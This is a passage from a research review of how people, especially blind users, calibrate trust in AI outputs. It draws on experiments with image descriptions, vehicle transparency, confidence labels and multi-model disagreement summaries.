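Links to sources are the most familiar second layer in today's AI products. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a link in the AI summary in 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

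A person who doesn't click isn't necessarily over-relying, because the summary may be right or the question may not matter much. Searches that produce summaries also tend to differ from searches that don't, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference between 8% and 15%. But people can't catch many errors by checking sources if they open them in one visit out of a hundred, and most of these people could presumably have read the page behind the link. If the woman opened the second layer as rarely, she would almost never see a warning about glare placed there.

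For a blind reader, opening a source may not be enough either. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about scientific documents and identifies the parts each answer is based on. The paper cautions that these references don't establish that an answer is correct. It also leaves open whether a blind reader can practically check an answer by opening a data file or the original PDF. For example, if the answer describes a graph, the link may lead back to that graph, which she can't see.

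### Errors nobody noticed

People can tell an interviewer only about the errors they found. Suppose a woman remembers catching five mistakes her app made in the past year. If it made only five, she caught them all, but if it made fifty, she missed nine in ten. She would give the same interview in both cases. Interviews can therefore show how people catch errors, but not how often they miss them.

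Logs record that someone closed the app after the first sentence, but not whether she was satisfied, interrupted or fed up. Asking her afterwards only partly solves this problem, because a person who accepts an assistant's misreading of a label will still call the interaction a success. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diary study, users considered 83% of the largest group of interactions successful, but that figure may include such errors.

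Someone who can see the photographs can find some of these hidden errors. That is how Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found so many wrong answers in their diary study. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues have published 408 of their 418 interactions, with the photographs, the conversations, and notes on each user's goal. Other researchers could check the interactions that users called successful and count how many relied on a wrong answer.

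## Experiments on how much vehicles and robots explain

Interviews and logs miss errors that users never noticed. In an experiment, researchers can decide when a machine goes wrong and count how often people make a mistake by following it. Many experiments on driverless cars can't measure this because the car never makes a mistake.

### Three amounts of information on one ride

For *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, 23 sighted and 12 visually impaired people watched three six-minute videos filmed from a seat in a simulated driverless car. The car took the same route each time, and only the sound differed:

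- The low version was meant to cover safety alone. The paper's list of messages gives it just two sounds, one for setting off and one for stopping.
- The medium version added sounds for manoeuvres and pedestrians, and spoken updates on the route. For example, a voice announced a road closure, a detour and a delay of one minute.
- The high version also pointed out two statues and described the surroundings on arrival, including which side was free for getting out.

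After each video, participants rated two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.10 with low information, 3.97 with medium and 3.94 with high. The amount of information accounted for roughly 23% of the variation in trust once other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.23), and researchers usually call 0.14 a large effect. Participants also felt they understood the situation better with more information (0.19), though only the high version scored significantly above the low one. The effect on how safe they felt was weaker (0.10), and no two versions differed significantly.

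Trust followed much the same pattern in both groups, but they differed more on how practical they found the system. Visually impaired participants' practicality ratings rose more than sighted participants' between low and medium information, then fell with high information, while sighted participants' ratings stayed level. Only three of the 12 visually impaired participants were blind, and some of the others could presumably read the car's large, high-contrast display. One blind participant wanted to hear more, such as the car's speed and how much of the route was left, while another visually impaired participant wanted to switch off "the sightseeing stuff".

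Since the low version was nearly silent, the experiment mostly shows that people prefer some information from the car to almost none.

The experiment can't show whether participants' trust was justified. The car in the videos handled the closure, an accident and the pedestrians correctly. If it had given the same messages but stopped at the wrong rest area, a blind participant would have heard the same things and probably given the same ratings. A rise in trust is good calibration only if the system deserved it. The experiment also can't show a reduction in over-reliance, because it contains no wrong outputs for people to act on.

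One sighted participant said the sounds made them more anxious, because if a sound came late they would worry that the car had not detected the pedestrian. This person was using the sounds to check the car, but a blind passenger who hears no sound can't tell whether the car has missed a pedestrian or the road is empty.

The paper rejects showing passengers how uncertain the car is, on the grounds that people with disabilities can't take over the driving and aren't allowed to. But the simulated car had no steering wheel, so sighted passengers couldn't take over either. Passengers can also use a warning for things other than driving. If a blind woman is warned that the car may be at the wrong house, she can stay in her seat and ring the friend she is visiting.

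*Information vs situation* (2025), an online experiment with 206 drivers, likewise found that more information raised trust and comfort. It also describes older studies with more mixed results. In a 2015 simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing the reason ("Obstacle ahead") and drove better when they did. They drove most safely when they heard both, but they also felt more negative. If Koo and colleagues had only asked drivers how they felt, they might have recommended the less safe option. Ha and colleagues found in 2020 that when people saw a situation as very risky, they trusted the car most if it explained nothing.

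### Getting out of the car

In *Light My Way*, Meinhardt, von Abel and colleagues (2025) tested PathFinder, a device that helps visually impaired passengers get out of a driverless car. When the car parks, a short announcement gives the direction and distance of the destination and mentions any cyclists or pedestrians to expect. The passenger then feels five buttons, one for each direction, which rise if something is in the way. The passenger can press a button briefly to hear what the obstacle is, or hold it down to also hear details such as its distance.

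Sixteen visually impaired people, ten of them legally blind, sat beside a real car door in front of three large screens. They used PathFinder in a city scene and a country scene, and also tried a version that spoke all the details on arrival. The study therefore compared layered information with much the same information given all at once. However, only the layered version used touch, so touch could explain the results as well as layering could.

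Participants rated PathFinder as less mentally demanding than speech alone, at 7.8 on average against 11.1, a large difference (partial eta squared of 0.44). Seven found speech alone overwhelming. "It says too much, and I have to concentrate hard," one said. People felt less safe in the city than in the country with speech alone, but about equally safe in both with PathFinder. The two versions did not differ significantly in usability or in how aware people felt of their surroundings, and people took about the same time with each, just under two minutes.

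One man complained that with PathFinder he had to search for information about the ground, which the spoken version gave him automatically. This is a drawback of layering. A passenger could stumble on rough ground because she never held down the right button.

PathFinder therefore seems to make the information easier to take in, which matters to people who have to listen to everything. But the information it gave was never wrong, and nobody got out of the car. To measure over-reliance, Meinhardt and colleagues could have sometimes left a button down when a signpost was in the way, and counted how many people planned to walk into it.

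### When the car malfunctions

Other researchers had drivers ride along a motorway in a simulated automated car that suddenly malfunctioned and pulled over. The drivers' trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 out of 7, then recovered to 5.74 after the car had driven normally for a while.

In a second experiment, the researchers told some drivers beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors, and had them experience a malfunction during practice. When the car failed on the main drive, these drivers' trust hardly changed, from 5.75 to 5.67, while the trust of unprepared drivers fell from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering. Each of these groups had only about a dozen people.

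Steady trust after a fault can be reasonable, because someone who already expects occasional faults learns little from one more. But the information had not significantly lowered drivers' trust at the start either. If people trust the car as much as ever after hearing about a weakness and then experiencing it, the information may have reassured them more than it corrected their trust. These drivers also knew at once that something had gone wrong, because the car signalled the fault and stopped, whereas a user gets no such sign when an AI assistant misreads a medicine label.

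### What, why and what next

Military researchers have studied a more precise version of layering. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sort what a robot or software agent can tell its operator into three levels:

1. What it is doing, including its goals and the action it proposes.
2. Why, including its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
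3. What it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

A supply robot might report that it is taking the northern road because the southern one is flooded, and that it will probably arrive in 40 minutes unless the rain gets worse. The model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next.

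The three levels don't have to come in order, unlike the stages in Endsley's account. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the first and third. The woman with the medicine bottle would then hear the dose and a warning that it might be wrong, but not which line of the label the app had read.

They also say they don't expect transparency to increase trust, because people should trust an unreliable agent less once they can see how it works. They judge success by whether people accept the agent's advice when it is right (correct acceptance) and reject it when it is wrong (correct rejection). More correct acceptance means less under-reliance, and more correct rejection means less over-reliance.

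### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) was an early test of the model. Volunteers directed a team of unmanned vehicles using plans recommended by a software agent. They completed three blocks of eight missions, and the agent's level of transparency differed in each block. They performed better when the agent was more transparent, without taking longer or finding the work harder.

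They also trusted the agent more, although it was wrong on three out of eight missions at every level. This extra trust may be justified, because an agent whose errors are easier to catch is more helpful, even if it makes just as many. But overall performance can also improve because people accept more good advice, while bad advice misleads them as often as before.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measured the two separately. In the experiment, 131 students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing speed, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. On half the missions, it showed only the weight it gave each factor. On the other half, it also showed its calculations and projected results. If the program had left out the effect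 of rain, for example, students could see that a rain symbol on the map was missing from the program's graph.

| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The extra information made students quicker, more trusting and more accurate overall, but almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from accepting correct advice more often. Students followed wrong advice just over a quarter of the time in both conditions, so their over-reliance did not measurably fall, even though the program's mistakes were visible on the screen.

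Bo and colleagues' appropriate reliance ratio still rises from about 3.1 to 3.4 on these figures. A single score can therefore improve without a clear drop in the errors people act on.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same pattern, and one by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. The most encouraging exception is *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which people knew beforehand how reliable the program was. Seeing more of the program's reasoning helped them reject wrong advice when its reliability was low, but not when it was high. People may examine an explanation closely only if they already have a reason to doubt the adviser.

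More information can also raise trust without making decisions more accurate. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a related experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, found that people given more information decided faster and reported more trust, but their decisions were more accurate only when the information came with a recommendation.

### Detail on request

Most of these experiments gave everyone a fixed amount of information. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much to see, which is closer to layered disclosure. Students did the same kind of task with a program that was right 80% of the time. In some missions they could ask to see its full reasoning without losing time.

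Participants asked on 41% of missions. In the first experiment, 12 of the 73 students never asked, and in the second, 21 of the 88 participants never did. Students in the first experiment asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of high-risk missions, against 37% of low-risk ones). This differs from the blind users who say they take most care over medicines and money, perhaps because losing part of a bonus is much less serious than taking the wrong dose.

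Students were no more accurate when they could choose how much information to see than when the amount was fixed, and in the first experiment choosing also made the work feel harder. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with more favourable results. People who could request information decided faster and trusted the system more than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and they were about as accurate. That may be the best argument for layers here, since it suggests that people can save time without making more mistakes.

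The 2025 experiments also did not replicate the main result of 2024. Students who always saw the full reasoning again accepted more right advice, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, they rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that mixing the two amounts of information within one session had confused people. They separated the two amounts in the second experiment, but full information still did not improve accuracy. It did improve accuracy when they pooled all their work with this task. The benefit is therefore probably real but small, and much of the evidence comes from one research group and from students.

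### People who could have managed alone

The students in the 2024 experiment were also much better able to judge advice than someone who can't check an assistant's output. In practice missions without any advice, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, more often than the program did. They had the map and all the figures, and they learned the right answer after every mission. If explanations did not help these students reject more wrong advice, there is little reason to expect the same kind of explanation to help someone who has nothing to compare the advice with.

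About half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, but overall they did no better than students who saw no labels. The labels were accurate, since the program was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident. Students rejected more of the wrong advice when the program was less confident (74%, compared with 64%), but they also accepted less of the right advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem among pilots who had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Confidence information made the pilots less likely to follow bad advice, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

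The task's design is another reason the labels might not help. The program's less confident recommendations were right 60% of the time, so the only alternative was right 40% of the time, and someone who knew nothing about the vehicles should have accepted every recommendation, whatever its label. The labels would be useful if there were a third option, such as asking somebody who knows the answer, because they would show which recommendations had a 40% chance of being wrong and which had only a 10% chance.

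## Experiments with blind users of AI image descriptions

A blind person who hears a description of a photograph often has only the description, whereas the students who chose between unmanned vehicles had the map and all the figures in front of them. Researchers have been testing how blind people deal with wrong descriptions for about a decade. The AI systems in these experiments make mistakes, unlike the simulated car in the videos.

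### Explaining away a wrong caption

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues report what they call the first evaluation of full-sentence computer captions with blind people. They watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong and explained that phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think" showed how confident the software was.

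In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that "our best days are behind us". The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but the picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage. A 56-year-old woman suggested that the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder was old. In another tweet, the *New York Times* asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The caption mentioned someone holding a tennis racquet, but the picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with his arm around the other. One man decided that the tennis player might be gay. Another couldn't explain the racquet but thought the explanation might be in the article.

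These people noticed that the captions didn't fit, but they looked for ways to explain the mismatch instead of suspecting an error. The software's statements of uncertainty made little difference. Participants heard them and sometimes laughed at them, and the man who was curious about the racquet found them the least useful information he got. He could accept that the racquet might be a badminton racquet or even a beach ball, but he didn't consider that there might be no sports equipment at all.

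The woman who imagined an old skateboarder said that she only half trusted the captions and never retweeted a photograph without asking her daughter. Yet she said she would probably have retweeted Clinton's photograph, and that her friends, who avoid politics, would have been annoyed. Her account of her caution therefore poorly predicted what she would do with a particular caption.

The study had only six participants, and the researchers asked them to think aloud, which may have encouraged them to invent explanations. Someone scrolling through Twitter at home might have moved on without inventing one.

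### Wording that stresses possible error

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users. Each person heard ten tweets with captions, each including a statement of confidence. Some heard how likely the caption was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others heard how likely it was to be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). Two more groups heard similar statements in words instead of percentages.

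Four of the captions clearly didn't fit their tweets. People who heard about the chance of error trusted these slightly less than people who didn't (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found them less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). They trusted four other captions, which fitted their tweets well, as much as the other group did, and found them more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Trust in the captions as a whole did not differ significantly between the groups, and it didn't matter whether the statements about error used numbers or words.

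This looks like better resolution in Lee and See's sense, because people doubted the suspicious captions more without trusting the software less overall. But a caption can fit a tweet and still be wrong. Of the four well-fitting captions, one described a bear swimming when the photograph showed two otters, another described a plate of food with broccoli when it showed pasta with pesto and basil, and a third mentioned one cat on a kitchen counter when there were three.

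The wording meant to encourage doubt made people rate several inaccurate captions as more helpful. It seems to have made them pay more attention to whether a caption sounded right. That helps people catch implausible errors, such as the one in the skateboarder caption, but not plausible ones, such as the one in the broccoli caption or most misread doses.

The software's confidence scores were also unreliable. It reported 94% confidence about the broccoli and 98% confidence that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse. Someone who trusted these figures would have been more likely to believe the mistakes.

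The differences between groups were small, and MacLeod and colleagues may have overstated their certainty about them. Their tests appear to treat four ratings from each of 100 people as 400 independent ratings. Some of the wording differed between the groups in strength as well as emphasis. When the software's confidence was 25% or less, one group heard "I'm only sort of confident" and another heard "I have absolutely no idea". Everyone heard the captions with a statement of confidence, so the experiment can't show whether such statements are better than none.

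### Exploring a picture by touch

In the 2022 ImageExplorer experiment, Jaewook Lee and colleagues tested whether exploring a picture by touch makes blind people more critical of its caption. Users move a finger over the picture and hear the name of each object they touch. They can then open an object to hear about its parts, which the University of Michigan calls the "second layer". *Beyond Being Accurate* credits exploring pictures this way, rather than reading captions, with making blind participants more sceptical of AI errors.

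A likely reason is that each object gives the user a chance to notice a contradiction. If someone explored the Clinton photograph and found a stage and a crowd but no skateboard, they would have a reason to doubt the caption. The University of Michigan says the app enables "independent verification", but the check is independent only of sighted helpers, because an AI model also identifies the objects and can miss a skateboard that is there or find one that isn't. Greater scepticism also has a downside if people come to doubt accurate captions just as much.

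Nair, Zhu and Smith (2023) report in *ImageAssist* that Lee and colleagues' participants found exploring pictures by touch mentally demanding and sometimes frustrating. Nair and colleagues built a similar system and had two blind men try it on a painting, an album cover and a floor plan. The men heard a brief description of each picture, then explored its main areas, and could double-tap some areas to find smaller ones inside. Both missed parts of the pictures even when they were trying to find everything, and one said, "Clearly, I missed a couple of details."

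The researchers added several aids, including a menu of everything in the picture, and tested them with nine other blind and low-vision people. The participants used the menu often, especially at the start and end of exploring a picture. A warning hidden behind one small area of a picture would be easy to miss, so a designer who puts warnings in a second layer should at least list them in the first.

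### How many errors people catch

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) counted how many of an app's mistakes blind and low-vision people notice. They sent 15 groceries and a phone to the homes of 12 people and read them a list of the products. Participants photographed each product with the URCam app, heard the app name it, and said whether they thought the name was right and how sure they were. They went through all the products twice.

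The app was right 76% of the time. Participants rejected about 4% of the correct labels but noticed only 49% of the errors on average. If agreeing with a label counts as following advice, Bo and colleagues' appropriate reliance ratio is about 1.9, which is considerably better than chance. Participants could often tell from the feel of a product that a label was wrong. One man knew that a can contained diced tomatoes and not chicken broth because broth is more liquid. But two flavours of LaCroix, a fizzy water, come in identical cans, and one woman realised there was a mistake only when the app called both apricot.

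People were almost as certain when they accepted a wrong label as when they accepted a correct one. They were certain or very certain in 84% of cases where the label was wrong and 90% where it was correct. Practice didn't help them notice more errors. They noticed 51% the first time and 46% the second, a difference that was not statistically significant, and they decided faster the second time. Eight of the 12 still disagreed that errors were difficult to identify, perhaps because they didn't know about the ones they had missed.

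The task was easier than everyday life in one way, because participants knew which 15 products they might be holding. The app was much simpler than today's assistants, which might misidentify fewer cans. However, Hong and Kacorri suggest that errors may be harder to detect in an assistant's long descriptions than in a short label.

URCam also signalled low confidence in individual cases by saying "Don't know" instead of guessing. This happened 216 times, and people usually responded by turning the product round and taking another photograph. The signal was useful because the next step was obvious. But nobody used a version of the app that always guessed, so the study can't show how many errors the signal prevented. About a quarter of the labels the app did give were wrong, and some people may have trusted those more because they knew the app could say "Don't know".

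### Nine descriptions of one picture

The most relevant experiment for layered disclosure is in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025). An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is an AI model that can write about a photograph it is given. Blind people already check apps' answers by comparing them across apps, and Chen and colleagues automated the comparison.

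Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each described the same picture three times. A fourth model then turned the nine descriptions into a merged description and a shorter summary. The merged description kept the variations, for example a table with a top of "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)", where the percentages are the shares of the nine descriptions that supported each version. The summary listed the models' agreements, their disagreements and the details only some of them mentioned. For a photograph of a living room, it included the disagreement that Claude described a bed where Gemini described an armchair or couch.

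All 15 participants were blind, though six had some light perception, and all had used AI image descriptions before. They worked through nine pictures, which Chen and colleagues chose because AI models were likely to struggle with them or give varying answers. Three were difficult for the models to interpret, such as a washing-machine dial. Three were poor photographs, including one of a medicine. The other three called for an opinion, such as whether a shirt and trousers matched.

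Each participant got a single description for three of the pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with the summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out any claim that was unreliable, meaning wrong, speculative or just an opinion. Afterwards they rated how reliable the information seemed.

| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
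|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims correctly identified | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly identified | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions identified | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of all these per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description. That figure comes from averages that also count false alarms and irrelevant comments. When these and opinions are excluded, people correctly identified 18 claims with a single description, 69 with the list and 91 with the summary. The increase from the single description to the summary is still about fivefold, so false alarms don't explain it.

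False alarms also rose, from 5 with a single description to 17 with the list and 13 with the summary. When people called a claim wrong or speculative, they were correct 78% of the time with a single description, 80% with the list and 88% with the summary. So they don't seem to have found more errors just by flagging claims more indiscriminately. The 78% is rough because it is based on only 23 such judgements.

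### More errors found, or more errors to find

Nine descriptions also contain more mistakes than one, so participants could find more of them without getting any better at finding them. Participants correctly identified 0.40 wrong or speculative claims per picture with a single description and 2.02 with the summary. Suppose, for illustration, that the single description had 2 such claims and the nine descriptions had 10 different ones between them. Participants would then have found about 20% of the errors both times.

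The choice of pictures adds to this problem. Hard pictures produce more mistakes and more disagreement between descriptions, so the summary includes more. With a clear photograph of a soup tin, all nine descriptions might be right, and the summary would add little. Participants found the variations less useful when the descriptions were similar.

Extra descriptions can also help users notice errors. If one description gives a dose as 6 milligrams and another gives it as 8, the conflict gives users a reason to doubt both. To separate this benefit from the effect of the added errors, researchers could ask all participants about the same right and wrong claims from one description. They could then compare how many of each people rejected with and without the other eight descriptions.

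The comparison between the list and the summary is fairer, because both came from the same nine descriptions. With the summary, people correctly identified 91 claims, compared with 69 with the list, and raised fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two in the total number of claims identified, so this could be chance. A real difference is plausible, though, because 13 of the 15 participants said the list was too much to process. Screen readers read text aloud in order, so users have to remember the first description while listening to the ninth.

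The summary also gave people a better reason for suspicion. With the list or the summary, people based nearly all their judgements on disagreements between descriptions. With a single description, the most common complaint was a lack of detail, accounting for 13 of the 24 claims identified. Lack of detail is a weak sign of error, since a model can invent plenty of detail. One woman thought the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's lyrics was very reliable because it never said "perhaps", but that chart produced some of the most factual errors in the study.

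Disagreement between models is also an imperfect sign of error. One woman marked a figure for Romania on a map as unreliable because only some of the models had mentioned it, but the figure was correct. People can also miss errors that all the models share, and another participant said she felt "pretty secure" about whatever the models agreed on.

One man suggested a way to use disagreements without counting models. The descriptions of the medicine differed on whether the bottle was square or round, and he pointed out that he could tell by touch if he were holding it. He would then distrust the model that got the shape wrong. This is sensible, but a model that gets the shape right may still misread the dose.

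### Less trust or better-placed trust

Perceived reliability fell from 5.78 to 3.93, so people trusted the information less. This may well have been calibration, as Chen and colleagues present it, because the pictures were difficult and the descriptions contained many errors. But a design that made people distrust every description, accurate or not, would have produced the same fall. To distinguish the two, the experiment needed some easy pictures with accurate descriptions, for which ratings should have stayed high if people were calibrated.

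The ratings also apply to different things, either a single description of a picture or nine conflicting ones. People who rate the nine know that they can't all be right, so they are almost bound to give a lower score.

Before the experiment, participants rated the reliability of AI image descriptions in general at an average of 4.56 out of 7. They then gave 5.78 to single descriptions of pictures chosen to be hard, after spending up to four minutes looking for faults in them. The two questions may not be strictly comparable, but participants seem to have trusted specific descriptions more than descriptions in general, like the woman who half trusted captions and would have retweeted the skateboarder.

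A single rating also can't show whether people doubted only the parts that deserved doubt. In *Unseen City Canvases* (2026), a study of access to public art, blind and low-vision people heard descriptions that contained some errors. One participant thought much of a description sounded reasonable, but said "the couple little weird hallucination things" made them question all of it. In Lee and See's terms, this person's distrust had low functional specificity. A summary that identifies exactly where the models disagree might confine such doubts to those claims, but to test this, researchers would have to ask people about the sound claims as well as the unsound ones.

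### Layers, signals and extra content

These experiments tested different kinds of help, and only some of it was layered.

| Experiment | Layers | Signal about a particular output | Was the content kept the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLeod and colleagues | None | Statement of confidence | Largely, but only the wording varied |
| ImageExplorer | Objects, then their parts | No explicit one, but users may find contradictions | No, touch added objects and positions |
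| Hong and Kacorri | None | "Don't know" | Nothing to compare it with |
| Chen and colleagues | Summary with a fuller merged description | Disagreements between descriptions | Roughly, between the list and the summary |

In Chen and colleagues' study, the summary and the merged description could work as two layers. One woman learned from the summary that the models' answers agreed on which Taylor Swift album mentioned alcohol most but differed on the references themselves. She then examined the references carefully. The summary showed her which part of the description to check, and the woman with the medicine bottle would need the same help if glare hid part of the dose.

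Participants liked this arrangement. Eleven of the 15 ranked the summary first, and seven of those ranked the merged description second. One woman had expected to prefer something "short and sweet" but changed her mind after hearing how much a single description left out. Participants disagreed about how to show the level of support for each claim. Five preferred the names of the models, four preferred percentages, two preferred words such as "well-supported", and four wanted no indication because the text sounded more natural without it. For those four, a designer might have to choose between a description that sounds natural and one that shows how many models support each claim.

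None of these experiments isolates the effect of layering. Everyone who got Chen and colleagues' summary also got the merged description, and the list condition included neither. If the summary condition did better, the reason could be that a model had compared the descriptions, that it had organised the text under headings, or that people could read a short version before a long one. To isolate the effect of layering, researchers would have to give another group the same text all at once.

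*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to separating the layers, though not with blind users. In this experiment, 27 people first solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They became more accurate when they saw the system's answer, and the explanation brought no further improvement. Their confidence, however, rose only after the explanation.

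That extra confidence could be more dangerous for someone who can't check the explanation. But the experiment shows only what each step added, not whether separating the answer from the explanation was better, because no group saw them together.

People can also rely too heavily on a case-specific signal. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) acknowledges this risk in the scores it proposes for the quality of a vision model's explanations, which are partly meant to help blind people judge the model's answers. It tested the scores with paid online participants and recommends extensive future testing with blind and low-vision people.

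### Judgements without consequences

None of the main experiments recorded a decision that mattered to the person making it. MacLeod and colleagues collected ratings, along with comments about what people would have retweeted. Hong and Kacorri's participants said whether a label was right but didn't have to cook with what was in the can. Chen and colleagues asked people to look for unreliable claims, and few people would spend four minutes doing that when they want to know what is in a photograph. The results may therefore show how well people can find errors when asked to, which is probably better than they do in everyday life.

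Chen and colleagues came closest to studying real decisions when they let participants try their own pictures. Participants chose 18, and the researchers counted 14 as involving serious uses, including the correct dose of a medicine, a healing wound and the path of a tornado. The researchers recorded what participants thought of the descriptions, but not whether the descriptions changed their plans.

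Some suitable decisions are safe enough to study, such as which photograph to post on social media, where a bad choice might be embarrassing but not dangerous. One of Chen and colleagues' participants often posts photographs and asks ChatGPT to choose the best one. During the experiment, he learned from one model's description that a picture was out of focus, and he said he would probably have missed this if he had asked only ChatGPT. Researchers could record which photographs people actually post, with and without a warning, and have sighted people judge them afterwards.

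In *Sighted by Default* (2025), nine visually impaired people acted on what three assistants told them in tasks such as finding a particular item among others and picking it up. One assistant followed a principle its designers call "Calibrated Honesty". But the researchers measured trust with a single rating and wanted to know whether honesty would raise it, whereas Chen and colleagues counted a fall in perceived reliability as a success. Either change could be an improvement, depending on how accurate the assistant is.

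No replication of Chen and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One would be useful, because the three models they compared are now old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes on the same pictures. People might then give more attention to the few remaining disagreements, or stop reading the summary because it usually lists none.

The closest recent work takes a different approach. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* gives blind readers a map they can explore by touch and spoken answers about the place, both on the same surface. They can check an answer against the map immediately, without finding another person or device. A reader who hears that a shop is north of the station can feel for both, though this only helps if the map shows them in the right places.

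## Experiments with users who lack the expertise, language or time to check

Most experiments on over-reliance involve sighted people who can't check an AI system's answer because they don't know the subject, can't read the language, or think checking would take longer than it's worth. These experiments tend to be much larger than the ones with blind users, and some count the wrong answers people accept separately from the right answers they reject. Some let people look things up and others don't, which affects what a disclosure can do for them.

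### Explanations that make checking quicker

Fok and Weld used a maze as their example of an explanation that lets people verify an answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had already run five maze experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

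The highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium-sized mazes. On the largest, which were 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of agreeing. Someone can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a route through it, so the route saves them little. A large maze takes a long time to solve, and many people just accept the suggestion unless they have a route, which they can check by following the line.

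Other results fit this account. When the system gave its route in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation, presumably because matching the words to the squares was tedious. When a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

In the most effective version, the route turned blue from the point where it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. However, the sample was small, and the warning was perfect only because the researchers had planted the errors themselves. A real system that could detect that its route went through a wall would presumably choose another route.

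Everyone in these experiments could have checked the answer with some effort. An explanation can't make checking quicker for someone who can't check at all, so the highlighted route has no real equivalent for the woman with the medicine bottle. She would gain more from easier access to outside evidence, such as a button that sends her photograph to a sighted volunteer. The blue line is more relevant to her because people could act on it without tracing the route. A spoken warning that the first digit is uncertain would work the same way, though it wouldn't always be right.

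### Sources and explanations for hard questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested people who lacked knowledge of the subject. They asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right. Participants saw answers that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity but attributed to "Theta", a made-up AI system. Half of the answers were right. Each came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

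| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources alone led people to accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer right ones. With both sources and an explanation, people accepted almost as many wrong answers as they did with neither, but they rejected the fewest right ones.

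People still weren't good at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they saw only the answer, they followed 67% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, which gives an appropriate reliance ratio of 0.86. A ratio below 1 means they would have done better by tossing a coin. This is largely because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Sources raised the ratio only slightly, to 1.08.

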